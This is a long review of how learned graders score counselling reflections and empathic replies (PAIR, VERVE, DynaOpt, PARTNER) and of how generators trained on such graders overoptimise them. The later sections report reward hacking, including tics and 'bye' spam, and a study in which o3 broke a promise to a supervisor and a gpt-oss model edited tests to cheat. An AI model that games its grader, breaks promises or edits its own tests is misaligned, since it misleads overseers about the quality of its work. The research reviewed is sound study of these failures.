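| VERVE without retries guided by PAIR | 49.6 | 40.9 | 64% | 48% |
| VERVE without paraphrase training | 44.6 | 43.0 | 52% | 38% |
| VERVE with neither | 17.0 | 12.8 | 74% | 58% |
| DRG | 44.6 | 48.6 | 43% | 27% |
| TG | 14.7 | 6.9 | 17% | 17% |

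VERVE's rewrites have an average score of almost 0.9, far above the 0.7 that counted as a complex reflection in PAIR's classroom trial, but they lose much of the original content. On PAIR's data, the full system keeps 44% of the key phrases, compared with 74% for the version with neither refinement. Its edit rate on the same data is 101%, which means there are more word changes than words in the text used for comparison. VERVE is therefore closer to writing a new reflection than to correcting the trainee's. The key-phrase measure somewhat overstates the loss because it misses ideas that are still there but expressed in different words.

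The rise in score is hard to interpret because PAIR both guides the rewriting and measures the result. If PAIR scores a poor rewrite too highly, VERVE stops retrying and the evaluation counts that rewrite as a success. The researchers kept the test responses out of PAIR's training data, which prevents memorisation but not this problem.

The table allows a rough estimate of its size. On PAIR's data, VERVE leads DRG by 35 points. Without the guided retries, it leads by only 5 there and trails by 8 on AnnoMI. Most of the lead therefore comes from the retries, which use the same scorer as the test and which DRG lacks. The retries may still produce better reflections, since blanking out more words gives the second network more freedom, but a higher PAIR score cannot show whether the reflections improved or merely came to suit PAIR.

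### "Reflection-sounding" language

Min and colleagues report in three sentences of the paper's limitations section that the scorer, PAIR, was better at identifying "reflection-sounding" language and often gave high scores to incoherent or factually wrong responses. They do not define "often" or give a count, and they present the sample rewrites without scores.

PAIR's training makes the finding believable. PAIR learned from mismatched pairs mainly to mark down responses on the wrong subject, but VERVE's second network receives the client statement and usually stays on the subject. The network also writes in reflective style whatever the content, so its remaining errors are mostly of sense or fact, which PAIR has had little training to detect. The false-positive rate from the classroom is therefore weak evidence about VERVE's output. For machine-written text, this informal admission also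 deserves more weight than the later journal article's favourable conclusion about PAIR, because the article's robustness tests did not cover such errors.

The researchers recommend treating the rewrites only as suggestions and filtering out harmful or toxic ones before students see them. A toxicity filter would presumably let through the sentence about past weight gain, because it is polite.

### Four students and two coaches

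Because of PAIR's flaws, Min and colleagues added two human evaluations. In the first, four doctoral students from their department who had no expertise in counselling compared 50 of VERVE's rewrites with those of DRG and TG. In each comparison, they had to choose a winner on fluency, coherence, specificity to the client and empathy.

| VERVE preferred over | Fluency | Coherence | Specificity | Empathy |
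|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRG | 61.5% | 56.5% | 58.5% | 62.0% |
| TG | 87.5% | 84.0% | 87.0% | 90.5% |

VERVE clearly beats TG. Its lead over DRG is less certain, especially in coherence. The percentages are consistent with 200 judgements per comparison (four students each judging 50 pairs), so VERVE would have beaten DRG on coherence by 113 to 87. Even if the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for VERVE's share would run from just under 50% to about 63%. The paper does not report how well the four students agreed.

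In the second evaluation, two professional coaches in motivational interviewing read 46 client statements, each with a machine rewrite and an expert's reflection in random order. They did not see the trainee's original. They preferred VERVE's rewrite 37% of the time and the expert's reflection 54%, and called the other 9% ties. DRG's rewrites beat the expert's reflections only 18% of the time. In a direct comparison between the two systems, VERVE won 68% of the time and DRG 23%.

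The raters judged the text themselves, so these results show that VERVE's advantage over the older methods is not just a product of how PAIR scores text. The 37% is also encouraging, because a coach who has just read the client's statement would rarely prefer a response that plainly contradicts it. A fair number of the rewrites must therefore be sound.

But both evaluations are comparisons, so a response can win even if both are bad. VERVE could win 56.5% of the coherence comparisons whether nearly all of its rewrites are coherent or nearly all are incoherent. The coaches' 54% is just as ambiguous, because the expert's reflection may have won because the rewrite was false or because it was accurate but shallow.

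None of the questions covered factual correctness. The students judged whether a response was "a coherent and relevant reply", and a response can meet that standard while making a false statement about weight gain. Min and colleagues explain that people find it hard to judge how faithful a rewrite is to the trainee's original, and disagree about it. Faithfulness to the client's statement should be easier to check, because that statement is usually only a sentence or two long.

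The human evaluations also cannot show how often PAIR was wrong, because the paper never compares the scores of individual rewrites with the raters' verdicts. The coaches could also have judged whether each rewrite misstated what the client had said. The share of misstatements among high-scoring rewrites would then have given an estimate of how often PAIR missed this error. If a quarter of 46 rewrites had been wrong, the margin of error would have been about 12 percentage points, which is wide but enough to tell a common fault from a rare one.

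### Lay raters and experts on the same reflections

Asking coaches about every response is expensive, so it would help if people without training could catch the incoherent ones. In *Towards In-Context Non-Expert Evaluation of Reflection Generation for Counselling Conversations*, Wu, Balloccu and colleagues (2022) proposed that lay raters first judge whether each reflection makes sense and fits the conversation, and that experts then judge the skill of those that pass. They argue that anyone who can follow a conversation can notice a reply that does not fit, but recognising good motivational interviewing takes training.

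To learn which faults lay people notice, the researchers asked six volunteers to read 60 reflections, some by therapists and some by language models, and describe any problems in their own words. The researchers grouped the answers into five categories. Most of the examples below come from a conversation with a client who wants her baby but dreads life in the suburbs.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
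|---|---|---|
| Malformed | Broken grammar, unclear references or confusing logic | A tangled sentence about picking up the phone |
| Off-topic | Little or no relevance to the conversation | A remark about not letting the children cross the street alone |
| Dialogue-contradicting | Conflicts with what the client has said | "you are not ready to have a baby" |
| Parroting | Repeats part of the conversation unnaturally | "So, you don't want to let your baby down", just after the client has agreed to this |
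| On-topic but unverifiable | Relevant, but with content the conversation does not support | VERVE's claim about past weight gain |

The six volunteers reached a kappa of only 0.37. They had no definition of coherence, and some objected to things like an intimidating tone, which the proposal leaves to experts.

A larger, later study, *Are Experts Needed?* (Wu, Balloccu and colleagues, 2023), recruited nine lay people and nine experts, many of them through an international network of trainers in motivational interviewing. The raters read excerpts from 15 counselling conversations, averaging 14 turns each. Each excerpt came with the therapist's real reflection and several machine-written ones, and the raters did not know which was which. The machine text came from GPT-2 in the first round (107 reflections) and from the much more fluent GPT-3 in the second (133 reflections). Both models are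 now long out of date, but comparing the two rounds shows how human judgement changes as text improves. Three lay raters and three experts judged whether each reflection was coherent and named the faults in those they rejected.

The experts called 38% of the GPT-2 reflections coherent and 82% of the GPT-3 ones. The lay raters called 41% and 65% coherent. Agreement within each group also changed.

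| Measure of agreement | Lay, GPT-2 | Lay, GPT-3 | Expert, GPT-2 | Expert, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Majority ratio, "coherent" | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Majority ratio, "incoherent" | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The majority ratio is the share of reflections given a label by at least one of the three raters that a second rater gave the same label. When an expert called a GPT-2 reflection incoherent, at least one of the other two agreed in three cases out of four. For GPT-3 reflections, at least one agreed in one case out of four.

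### Agreement when errors are rare

The experts' two kappas for GPT-3 text, 0.04 and 0.42, are calculated from the same judgements and differ only in how they define chance agreement. The higher one, Randolph's kappa, treats the two labels as equally likely, so chance agreement is always 50%. Its values imply that two experts agreed on about 72% of the reflections in the GPT-2 round and 71% in the GPT-3 round, so agreement barely changed.

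Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from how often the raters use each label. In the GPT-2 round, about 43% of the experts' labels were "coherent" when the therapists' own reflections are included, and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree about 51% of the time (0.43² + 0.57²). In the GPT-3 round, the share was about 81%, which raises chance agreement to about 69%. The observed agreement of 71% is barely higher, so kappa falls almost to zero.

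Wu and colleagues conclude that the imbalance distorts Fleiss' kappa and that both groups are reliable. Their conclusion about reliability is fair for confirming that a reflection is acceptable, because when one expert called a reflection coherent, another nearly always agreed, but it is too generous for finding incoherent reflections. Three raters who flagged reflections at random, as often as the experts did, would reach a majority ratio for "incoherent" of about 0.65 in the first round and 0.20 in the second. Most of the fall in the experts' ratio from 0.75 to 0.25 therefore comes from incoherent text becoming rarer. But 0.25 is very close to the random 0.20, so one expert's objection to a reflection in the GPT-3 round did little to predict whether a second expert would object.

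This could be because the remaining faults were subtle or because they were matters of taste. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody planted errors in the text and there is no answer key. For the same reason, it measures agreement between people, not how many errors they catch.

To compare lay raters with experts, Wu and colleagues scored each reflection from 0 to 3 by how many lay raters found it coherent, and again by how many experts did. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74 for GPT-2 and 0.44 for GPT-3. Some of that drop is expected when most reflections are good, because both groups have fewer clear failures to mark down. The rest is probably due to a real difference in what the groups consider a fault.

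### Lay screening before expert judgement

Parroting accounts for much of the difference. It made up 19% of the lay raters' labels on GPT-3 reflections and 7% of the experts'. In one conversation, a client complaining that her mother has been going through her things says "it's my stuff". Another model in the study, BART, answered "Okay. So, it's your stuff." All three lay raters rejected this as parroting, while all three experts accepted it. The experts presumably saw it as a simple reflection, which is meant to repeat the client's words back.

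Screening by lay raters would therefore reject responses that experts consider good practice. When GPT-3 wrote simple reflections modeled on textbook examples, lay raters marked more than 40% of them as parroting in three of the four settings tested, while experts marked 18% to 24%. An easy fix is to let lay raters apply the parroting label but not reject a reflection for it. The other fault labels come to about 16% for lay raters and 11% for experts, a much smaller gap.

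A screen that lets bad reflections through is harder to repair. Raters had difficulty agreeing on the two faults closest to factual error. In the GPT-3 round, the lay raters' majority ratio was 0.16 for reflections that contradict the conversation and 0.23 for those that add unsupported content. The experts' ratios were 0.30 and 0.12. Some of the ratios for individual faults are based on fewer than ten reflections, so the exact values mean little. Still, a screen that requires two raters to name the same fault would miss many cases. It would be safer to send an expert any reflection that even one lay rater considers contradictory or unsupported, although this would save less of the experts' time.

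The lay raters also judged the same text differently depending on the text around it. The same 15 reflections by real therapists appeared in both rounds. Lay raters labeled them "coherent" 84% of the time among GPT-2 reflections and 60% among GPT-3 reflections. The experts went from 82% to 73%, a change small enough to be chance. One of the therapists' reflections reads "it's– that's– it's your stuff", an accurate transcript of hesitant speech. All three lay raters and all three experts accepted it in the first round. In the second, two of the three lay raters rejected it as parroting, and one expert marked it as malformed. Wu and colleagues suggest that the fluent GPT-3 text may have made the therapist sound less fluent to some raters, which could explain the expert's label. If so, the comparison affected the expert's judgment even though the instructions had told raters that such hesitations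 were normal.

*How Well Can Large Language Models Reflect?* (Başar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used only lay raters. It cites the 2023 study as showing that non-experts evaluate reflections as effectively as experts, but that study tested only judgements of coherence. The 184 online raters scored reflections by therapists, GPT-4 and two other models on appropriateness, specificity, naturalness and engagement, each from −3 to 3. GPT-4 scored higher than the therapists on all four. When the raters compared responses side by side, only one of GPT-4's four versions ranked significantly above the therapists.

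The examples suggest that the raters rewarded reassurance, advice and information over reflection. One client admits to drinking a little more since a divorce but does not think it is much of a problem. The therapist's reply, "It doesn't feel like a problem to you right now", is a good simple reflection, but it averaged −2.6 for appropriateness. GPT-4's long paragraph of reassurance and advice received the maximum of 3. A reply from Llama-2, another language model, also received 3. It tells the client "you're still in the harmful range" and ends by asking for more information. Under the MITI scheme, that reply is mostly information and a question.

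In another conversation, a client remarks that studying for law school would probably mean less drinking. GPT-4 praised the client for understanding that certain behaviours distract from the client's goals, but the client had not said this. Başar and colleagues found this misreading by examining the text themselves. They conclude that GPT-4's high scores reflect the expectations of non-experts rather than the professional standards of motivational interviewing, and they recommend expert raters for future work.

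### Confident wording and missed errors

Studies of counselling have not planted false statements in reflections and counted how many raters notice. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) comes closer, using people's ratings of the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Participants could barely tell them apart, but the comparison does not show whether the style of the answers explains this difficulty.

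Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied errors and style separately. They started with AI-written explanations of moral judgements about a picture and a short scenario, and checked that these were free of errors. They then edited some to leave out a necessary step, contradict themselves or include an invented detail. They also varied the wording, from hedged ("perhaps", "seems") through neutral to confident ("clear", "without doubt"). Each of 800 online workers read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

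| Explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Even when asked directly about errors, a third of readers missed the invented details and about 60% missed the omissions. Confident wording lowered the log-odds of reporting an error by 0.49 compared with neutral wording, which multiplies the odds by about 0.61. A reader with a 66% chance of reporting an invented detail in neutral wording would have about a 54% chance if the wording were confident.

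Confident wording had no measurable effect on how much readers trusted the system or agreed with its verdict. A survey of trust alone would therefore have missed the effect on error detection. Park and colleagues estimate a single effect of tone across all the explanations, including the sound ones, so their result doesn't show whether confident wording makes real errors harder to see or makes people less willing to report any error, real or imagined. A rater's verdict would be too lenient in either case.

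Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, describe something similar in people who assessed several chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance and consistency. They also relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, and so accepted well-formed wrong answers. The evidence is mostly qualitative, and the tasks and rating forms changed together between rounds, so the study supports the experiment by Park and colleagues but adds little precision.

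Rewriting by AI can make a text more convincing. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), participants read texts about artificial sweeteners before and after AI models had passed them along about a hundred times. They found the later versions more credible, whether the original was cautious or assertive. They also rated the cautious text's level of confidence as more appropriate after the rewriting (4.74 against 3.72), even though firmer statements had replaced the hedges and the evidence about sweeteners was the same. VERVE rewrites a response a handful of times at most, but it too can replace a tentative question with a firm statement.

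People's preferences are also a poor guide to what helps them judge correctly. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) tested rhetorical styles for AI advice on whether claims were true. The style participants liked best did not significantly improve their accuracy after statistical correction. VERVE's human evaluations recorded only preferences. Asking raters directly whether each rewrite misstated the client would have been a better test, though Park and colleagues' results suggest that raters would still have missed some errors, particularly in confidently worded text.

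## Training text generators to raise a style score

VERVE uses PAIR's score to decide whether a rewrite needs another try. Developers can also use such a score to train the text generator, usually by *reinforcement learning*. The generator writes several responses to the same client, a grader gives each one a score, called a *reward*, and the training program adjusts the generator's internal numbers to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. After many rounds, the generator mostly writes the kind of text that scored well.

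Training a generator to raise a grader's score can make the grader's errors much more common. Suppose 10% of a generator's responses are good reflections, 2% are worded like reflections but are false, and 88% are advice. The grader gives 0.9 to both kinds of reflection and 0.2 to the advice. If training removes the advice and keeps the two kinds of reflection in the same proportion, one response in six is a false reflection, up from one in fifty. If the false reflections score slightly higher than the good ones, further training increases their share until they replace the rest. The grader has not changed, and would make no more errors on students' work than before.

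### Three rewards for writing reflections

Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues used PAIR as a reward in *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* (2024). Their generator was the base version of T5, a small language model by 2024 standards. They combined PAIR's data with 1,184 exchanges from online support forums and first trained T5 to imitate good reflections. Then they applied reinforcement learning with three rewards.

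The reflection reward is the score from the original PAIR scorer, used without retraining. The fluency reward is the inverse of *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a general language model predicts the words of a text, so more predictable wording gets a higher reward. The coherence reward comes from a RoBERTa classifier trained to distinguish real pairs of client statements and responses from mismatched ones.

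Because the coherence reward was trained on random mismatches, it shares PAIR's weakness. A generator can therefore score well on both with a reflection that stays on the subject but misreports what the client said.

For each client statement, the program samples ten responses and compares each one's reward *R*ⱼ with the average reward *R̄* of the ten. Training then reduces

loss = average over *j* of [(*R̄* − *R*ⱼ) × log *P*(response *j*)] + β × drift,

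where *P* is the probability that the generator gives to the response. If a response beats the average, the bracket multiplying its log probability is negative, and the program lowers the loss by making that response more probable. *Drift* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets how heavily drift counts. The penalty is there to stop the generator from producing unnatural text for the sake of reward. (The paper prints a minus sign before the penalty, which would encourage drift and is presumably a misprint.)

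*R* has to be a single number, so the three rewards need weights. The simplest method gives them equal weight throughout. The new method, DynaOpt, adjusts the weights with a *multi-armed bandit*, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. It has four options: raise the weight of reflection, fluency or coherence, or leave the weights alone. If it picks reward *i*, which it does with probability *p*ᵢ, the weight changes to

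new *w*ᵢ = old *w*ᵢ × exp(γ / (*K* × *p*ᵢ)),

where *K* is the number of options and γ controls the size of the step. The program then rescales the weights to sum to one. After a further stretch of training, it measures how much the three rewards have risen on separate examples, and the bandit becomes more likely to repeat a choice that was followed by a large total rise. A variant called C-DynaOpt also takes the current weights and reward levels into account when choosing. An older method, DORB, trains on only one reward at a time and uses a bandit to pick it.

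All this tuning relies on the same three graders. If PAIR overrates a certain kind of response, DynaOpt registers the higher score as progress.

### The same four models, scored twice

Two experts in motivational interviewing rated a random sample of 100 generated reflections. They scored each from 0 to 2 on coherence, fluency and reflection, where a reflection score of 0 meant non-reflection, 1 meant simple and 2 meant complex. The table shows their average scores as percentages of the maximum, next to the automatic scores from the same training run.

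| | Equal weights | DORB | DynaOpt | C-DynaOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, PAIR | 69.4 | 64.2 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| Reflection, experts | 28.3 | 25.3 | 32.1 | 29.9 |
| Coherence, classifier | 86.5 | 86.9 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Coherence, experts | 62.5 | 62.8 | 63.6 | 63.7 |
| Fluency, inverse perplexity | 45.7 | 47.4 | 46.3 | 46.6 |
| Fluency, experts | 60.3 | 55.9 | 59.4 | 58.9 |

In the classroom trial, PAIR scores of 0.7 and above counted as complex reflections. DynaOpt and C-DynaOpt average slightly above 0.7, and the other two models slightly below. The experts' averages correspond to 0.51 to 0.64 on their original scale, between a non-reflection and a simple reflection. For the averages to be this low, at least 36% of DynaOpt's ratings and at least 49% of DORB's must have been "non-reflection".

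PAIR's scores are not calibrated, so the gap of about 40 points is not an error rate. PAIR's training only required certain distances between the scores of better and worse responses, so a score of 0.74 does not correspond to a percentage. The averages also don't prove that PAIR gave high scores to many non-reflections. It could have scored nearly all of DynaOpt's non-reflections below 0.3 and reached the same average by scoring almost everything else near the maximum. Since the experts found almost no complex reflections, PAIR would then have overrated simple reflections.

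Most of the gap was probably there before reinforcement learning. Over five runs, DynaOpt raised the average PAIR score by only 7.8% relative to the model trained only to imitate reflections, so that model must have started at roughly 0.68. Min and colleagues did not ask the experts to rate that model's output or any reflections by humans, so the study does not show whether experts would consider the responses better or worse after reinforcement learning. It is better evidence that PAIR overrates machine-written reflections than that the generator learned to exploit PAIR.

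PAIR ranked the models in the same order as the experts, except that it swapped the top two. This is weak evidence that PAIR can be used to choose between models. Of the 24 possible orders, 4 would match at least as well, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. The experts' ratings also differ by only 7 points from best to worst, and the paper reports neither margins of error nor a measure of agreement between the two experts. On fluency, the automatic order is the exact reverse of the experts', although those differences are small too. The sizes of the automatic and expert fluency scores cannot be compared, because the automatic measure scores how predictable the wording is and the experts rated how natural it is.

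The coherence gap is about 23 points. The classifier measures how easily a response can be told apart from a random one, which is an easier standard than the experts' question of whether it addresses the client's concerns and follows logically. In one published example of the difference, a teenager complains that the whole family needs therapy but "my parents refuse to take action". The model with equal weights answers that the parents are telling the teenager that the family needs therapy. DORB answers that the parents are fed up with a lack of action from the teenager's part of the family. Both responses stay on the subject but reverse who wants what. DynaOpt and C-DynaOpt avoid the mistake with vaguer responses, such as "You're questioning if there's any way you can get out of this situation."

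Reinforcement learning also made all the models repeat more of the client's words, though no reward was designed to produce this. Their edit rate, which measures how far a response departs from the client's wording, fell by 5% to 9%. The coherence classifier may have encouraged the repetition, since shared words are an easy sign that a response was meant for a particular client.

### PARTNER and its empathy classifier

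Min and colleagues modelled their fluency and coherence rewards on an earlier system, PARTNER, which Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*. PARTNER, which is built on GPT-2, rewrites the replies that volunteers post on TalkLife, a peer-support platform, to make them more empathic. At each step it takes the distressed person's post and two sentences of the reply as input, then either stops or selects a place to insert or replace a sentence and writes the new one.

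Few examples of poor replies with expert corrections existed, so Sharma and colleagues made their own pairs by deleting the most empathic sentence from each of a set of highly empathic replies. They trained the model to restore the missing sentence, then trained it further using reinforcement learning with four rewards.

| Reward | What raises it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | A classifier's score rises from the original reply to the rewrite | 1.0 |
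| Fluency | A general language model finds the wording predictable | 10 |
| Coherence | The new sentence seems to belong with the rest of the reply | 0.1 |
| Specificity | The post and the reply make each other more probable | 0.1 |

The empathy classifier is a RoBERTa network with an accuracy of about 80%. Its scores run from 0 to 6, with up to two points each for expressing warmth, showing understanding and exploring the person's feelings. The specificity reward is meant to stop a system from answering everyone with "I understand how you feel".

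The coherence reward is a probability with a weight of 0.1, so losing all coherence lowers a rewrite's total reward by at most a tenth of what one extra point of empathy adds. The coherence reward also compares the new sentence only with the other sentences of the reply, not with the post. Sharma and colleagues chose the weights by trying three values for each.

They then trained versions without some of the parts. Word variety in the table is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the number of words.

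| Version | Rise in empathy score | Coherence | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PARTNER | 1.64 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Without coherence reward | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Without specificity reward | 1.61 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the rise in empathy score and reduced word variety by a tenth. The coherence reward made almost no difference to coherence, as expected from its small weight. PARTNER had the lowest coherence score of the five systems in the study. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to its longer replies, since a one-sentence reply automatically scores 1.0.

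As with VERVE, the classifier that supplied PARTNER's reward also measured its success, so human judgements matter more. Six graduate students in clinical psychology preferred PARTNER's rewrites to those of all four competing systems for empathy and specificity. For empathy, they preferred PARTNER's rewrites to those of versions without the coherence or specificity reward about 55% of the time. PARTNER's rewrites lost to those by human experts 80% to 90% of the time.

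The students did not judge whether a rewrite described the person's situation correctly. In one example, someone writes that they overthink everything their friends say and are "sick of being so paranoid". PARTNER adds that it is hard to be around "such people" when they treat the writer like that. The addition is warm and on topic, but it blames the friends for what the writer describes as a personal habit.

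GPT-2 and T5 are now obsolete, and current models rarely write such clumsy text. But later research has shown that using better generators does not fix the underlying problem with learned rewards.

### How far a reward can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a generator is trained for too long on an imperfect grader. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large model, then optimised generators against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

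The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*, which means generating *n* responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The gain in gold score then follows

gain = *d* × (α − β*d*), with *d* = √KL and KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Here *d* measures distance from the original generator, α is the initial benefit of optimising, and β is how quickly the grader's errors reduce that benefit. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the grader picks from about 1,400 candidates. Picking from 60,000 raises the grader's score further, but the gain is only 1.16. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on data up to *n* = 1,000 and then found it held at 60,000. Reinforcement learning gives a similar curve, *d* × (α − β log *d*).

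Random error in the grader can explain only part of this. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then the share of any rise in score that is real equals

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If noise varies half as much as quality by this measure, two thirds of the rise in score comes from better quality. Quality would always improve, but more slowly than the score. It would fall only if the grader made some other kind of error, such as one that gets worse as the text becomes less like the grader's training examples.

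Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score in these experiments. A drift penalty like the one Min and colleagues used did not raise it, because the gold score at any given amount of drift was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty acted much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that under simplifying assumptions the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

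√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and *K* is the allowed drift. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further drift brings no real benefit. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only about 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model in the role of human judgement, the formula fitted the peak gains closely, although plain log *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest grader. These studies used simulated preferences, which are tidier than those of real people.

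### Counselling rewards in 2026

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall in counselling. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model at Sword Health, a digital health company, using rewards from a learned grader that predicts which reply a clinical psychologist would prefer. They measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support conversations.

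The grader's score rose throughout the 200 steps of training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. That opening is harmless in one reply, and a psychologist comparing two replies might reasonably prefer it, but it becomes a tic when most replies begin with it. Between the best checkpoint and the last quarter of training, the MindEval rating for communication problems typical of AI fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while the rating for clinical accuracy and competence fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. The damage was therefore mostly to style, which one might have expected the preference grader to judge best.

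Baldo and colleagues also tried penalizing bad habits that the grader seemed to reward. Every five steps, another language model examined a sample of high- and low-scoring replies and described any such habits. A separate model then checked each new reply for them, and each one it found lowered the reply's reward by 0.5. With this penalty, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, even though the learned grader gave lower scores than before. Retraining the grader on these habits was not enough by itself to prevent the problem.

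In other work on emotional support, *RLVER* (2025) found that models rewarded for improving a user's mood tended to settle on stock replies such as "I'm here for you" unless they reasoned before answering. *Empathy-R1* (2025) rewards an answer if a small trained model rates it as close enough in meaning to the question. This should rule out irrelevant answers, but it may still reward answers that contradict the person.

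### Habits that come along with the reward

Training can make a habit more frequent merely because it is common in high-scoring text. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot that was rewarded for replies that a learned grader predicted users would mark with a heart. Users tend to send hearts when a conversation is ending, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. After training, the share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

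*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduced the effect in a toy model where the reward depended only on the quality of an action. An unrewarded trait still became more common if it was positively correlated with quality, and less common if the correlation was negative. The change closely followed the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how selection shifts the average of a trait. A trait that no action had at the start could not spread, however strong its correlation with reward.

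Reward models contain many such correlations. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models on answers altered to be vaguer or to contain more jargon, and found that the models' preferences differed from people's by more than 50%. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even leading reward models have biases involving agreement with the user, overconfidence and a preference for familiar phrasing.

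Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a small Llama model. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor open-ended accuracy changed, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. They also examined 30 published methods for removing biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a substitution. They recommend testing the text that the generator writes after training and tracking several biases at once.

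Training a model to write warmly does not necessarily make it less truthful. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute an earlier finding that it does. They trained models on ordinary chatbot conversations, either as written or rewritten to be warmer. One Llama model's accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with both versions, so the warmth did not cause the drop. They attribute such losses mainly to training on conversations unlike the test questions.

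Their own results are less favourable to warmth on a test of whether models contradict their beliefs under pressure. With training data closer to the test tasks, uniformly warm answers lowered the honesty scores of all three models by 0.09 to 0.23. Adapting the tone to the task lowered the score less in two models and raised it in the third. Warmth may therefore be safe when comforting someone but harmful when the task calls for a firm correction.

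### Models that aim at the grader

A generator that opens with "Okay" has learned a pattern that happened to score well. A more capable model may learn a general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers' wishes.

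To test whether a model follows its grader, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader prefers one style of code and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave. If each copy then writes code in the style it has learned the grader likes, the model is following the grader.

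Researchers applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other parties against each other.

Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it could then finish its task only by using that tool.

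| Rate of breaking the promise | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Swapping the preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and about 68 at the late stage. The late model's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any documents, so the larger change is the drop to 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A model could therefore do well on an honesty test because it expects the test to reward honesty.

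Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that another group had trained until it cheated on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, it shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the shift only from 2 points to 15.

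The evidence on o3 comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the rise was weaker or uncertain on some of those tasks. The method also depends on the models believing the documents. The researchers checked it on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party for two of them but gave mixed results for the third, which was trained to please users. The researchers think this model had not learned its role well.

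The graders in these experiments scored code, so the results may not carry over to a model trained on a counselling score. If they do, adding more examples of good reflections to the training might not help. A reward-seeking model would write sound reflections wherever it predicted that the grader would require them, so it would receive no low scores that training could use to correct it.

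## Automatic essay scoring and nonsense essays

People taking an exam can also tailor their writing to the grader, and this has been documented for longer in essay scoring than in counselling. Ellis Page developed the first essay-scoring program in the 1960s. The best-documented engine today is e-rater, which the US-based Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used since 1999. It helps mark essays in the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language.

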